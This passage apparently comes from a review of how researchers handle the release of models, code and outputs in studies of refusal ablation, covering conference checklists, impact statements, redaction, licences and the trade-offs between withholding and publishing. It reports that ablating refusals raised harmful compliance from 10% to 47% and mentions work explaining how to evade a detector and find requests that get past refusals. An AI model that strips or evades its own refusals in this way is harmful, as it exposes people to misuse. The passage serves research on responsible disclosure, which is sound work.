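Differences between types of organisation are harder to separate from differences between fields. All three companies (OpenAI, Cracken and Hurtado's employer, Moonsong Labs) withheld their weights, but at least Cracken had commercial reasons to do so. Among university researchers, Young published most of his models, Carleo's team set up an application process, and David and Gervais released none.

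### What conferences ask

Conferences could make precautions easier to compare by asking all authors the same questions. In 2024, when Arditi's team presented its paper at NeurIPS, the conference used a checklist to ask authors whether their papers described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and the guidance listed access restrictions, usage rules and safety filters as examples of safeguards. The conference's code of ethics includes a similar request.

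A question about data and models is poorly suited to research on refusal ablation, because a team that publishes its code but no weights could reasonably answer "not applicable", even though readers can use the code to make the model.

Free-form impact statements are not always more informative. Khindkar and Povarova conclude in a single paragraph that the benefits to safety research outweigh the risk of misuse, without discussing whether they could have withheld anything. Carleo and colleagues separately discuss the benefits, the misuse risk (which they rate as moderate), the release of each artifact and the limits of their conclusions. They also advise anyone who extends the work to more dangerous flaws to reassess the risk before releasing anything. Readers can check a statement like this against what the team released.

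In the neighbouring field of AI agents that carry out hacking tasks on their own, papers often acknowledge a risk but do little to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on such agents. Of the 27 that released code or prompts, 19 acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only four described a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or reporting a weakness to those affected. Of the 27 that withheld code and prompts, 12 acknowledged possible misuse, and the review found no concrete countermeasure other than the withholding itself.

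In that review, 68% of preprints released artifacts, compared with 40% of the other papers. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant, so the review gives no firm evidence that the type of publication affects how careful researchers are.

### Precautions that undercut each other

The most common conflict is between withholding a model and publishing the means of making it. Carleo and colleagues withheld the scripts they used to ablate their models but name the public tool and print the settings for each model. They plan to take applications for their files once a publisher accepts the paper, but others could make similar ones without applying. David and Gervais withheld their fine-tuned models but plan to publish the training code and data. Since their largest model has three billion parameters, repeating the training should not take much computing power.

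Hurtado shares his code only on request, but his paper explains how to evade the detector. People who don't want to identify themselves have to write their own code, which might take a capable programmer a few days.

Carleo's team also withheld the flawed programs that its models wrote. This is harder to justify than withholding the models, because the programs are probably the team's most useful artifact for defenders and its least useful for attackers. Developers of flaw-finding software need examples of flawed programs, and the team itself observes that any introduction to this kind of flaw explains how to create one.

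Sometimes one precaution makes another harder to follow. David and Gervais prefer temporary interventions for high-risk testing. But simple temporary ablation did badly in their main comparison, the source of the figures that Young cited:

| Version of the model | Score on security tasks | Compliance with unrelated harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 10% |
| Simple temporary ablation | 0.50 | 47% |
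| A second kind of temporary ablation | 0.51 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on security tasks | 0.87 | 13% |

Fine-tuning made the models far more useful for security work and hardly more willing to help with other harmful requests, but it also produced files that could leak. A team that worries mainly about its own users might prefer the fine-tuned model. If theft is the main concern, the team might accept the worse results of the second kind of temporary ablation.

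The figures are too rough to base the choice on. The harmful compliance rates come from ten requests to each of three models, so the difference between 10% and 13% is a single answer. The fine-tuned models were also trained on similar security tasks, which probably accounts for much of their higher score.

### Precautions that reinforce each other

Publishing only totals works better when a person has read the answers first. Two members of Carleo's team read every program that at least one automatic detector had flagged as flawed, including 473 of the 630 answers from the ablated models. They agreed on about 90% of the programs before discussing the rest. They did not read the unflagged answers, so they may have missed some flaws.

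The team also checked 100 responses by hand for refusals that its software had missed, and found three. Readers cannot see the programs, but they have more reason to trust these totals than Young's refusal rates, which come from automatic judges alone.

David and Gervais removed harmful answers from the files they planned to publish, then ran an automatic search for any they had missed and found none. The search was sensible for a study with 5,760 answers, because nobody is likely to reread them all before publication.

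The check can miss harmful answers, however. The team's software identifies refusals by looking for set phrases, and the redaction covers only the remaining answers. If a model apologised and then helped anyway, the software could count the answer as a refusal and leave it in the public files. A missed answer would probably do little damage here, because the harmful requests were general and did not ask for working attack instructions, but a study with more dangerous requests would need a better check.

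Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the models' answers. In his 2025 paper, Young limited the harmful text he generated or stored to what automatic refusal detection required. In his 2026 audit, he kept the answers privately and reused those from 19 models in a companion study. He could confirm from checksums that the answers were the same, and reusing them meant he did not have to generate more harmful text. Deleting answers protects better against a leak, but it prevents anyone from correcting the labels later. A private archive is the better choice if the team can secure it and somebody may need to check the results.

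A licence also needs support from other precautions. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) presents a tool for measuring how deep a model's refusals about biological weapons go, under a licence that forbids using it in weapons or to violate human rights. The paper argues that the usual open-source licences offer no legal remedy against somebody who uses the tool to find requests that get past refusals. But a court can act only against an identified person, so the licence would be more useful with a gate that verified who downloaded the tool.

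Fafuła avoided most of these decisions by using models that someone else had altered and asking them about share prices. He released no new altered models and had no harmful answers to withhold. To guard against faults in the altered models, he compared their files with the originals and checked that both versions received the same instructions. This approach could work for many studies of other behaviour, but for few studies of refusal itself.
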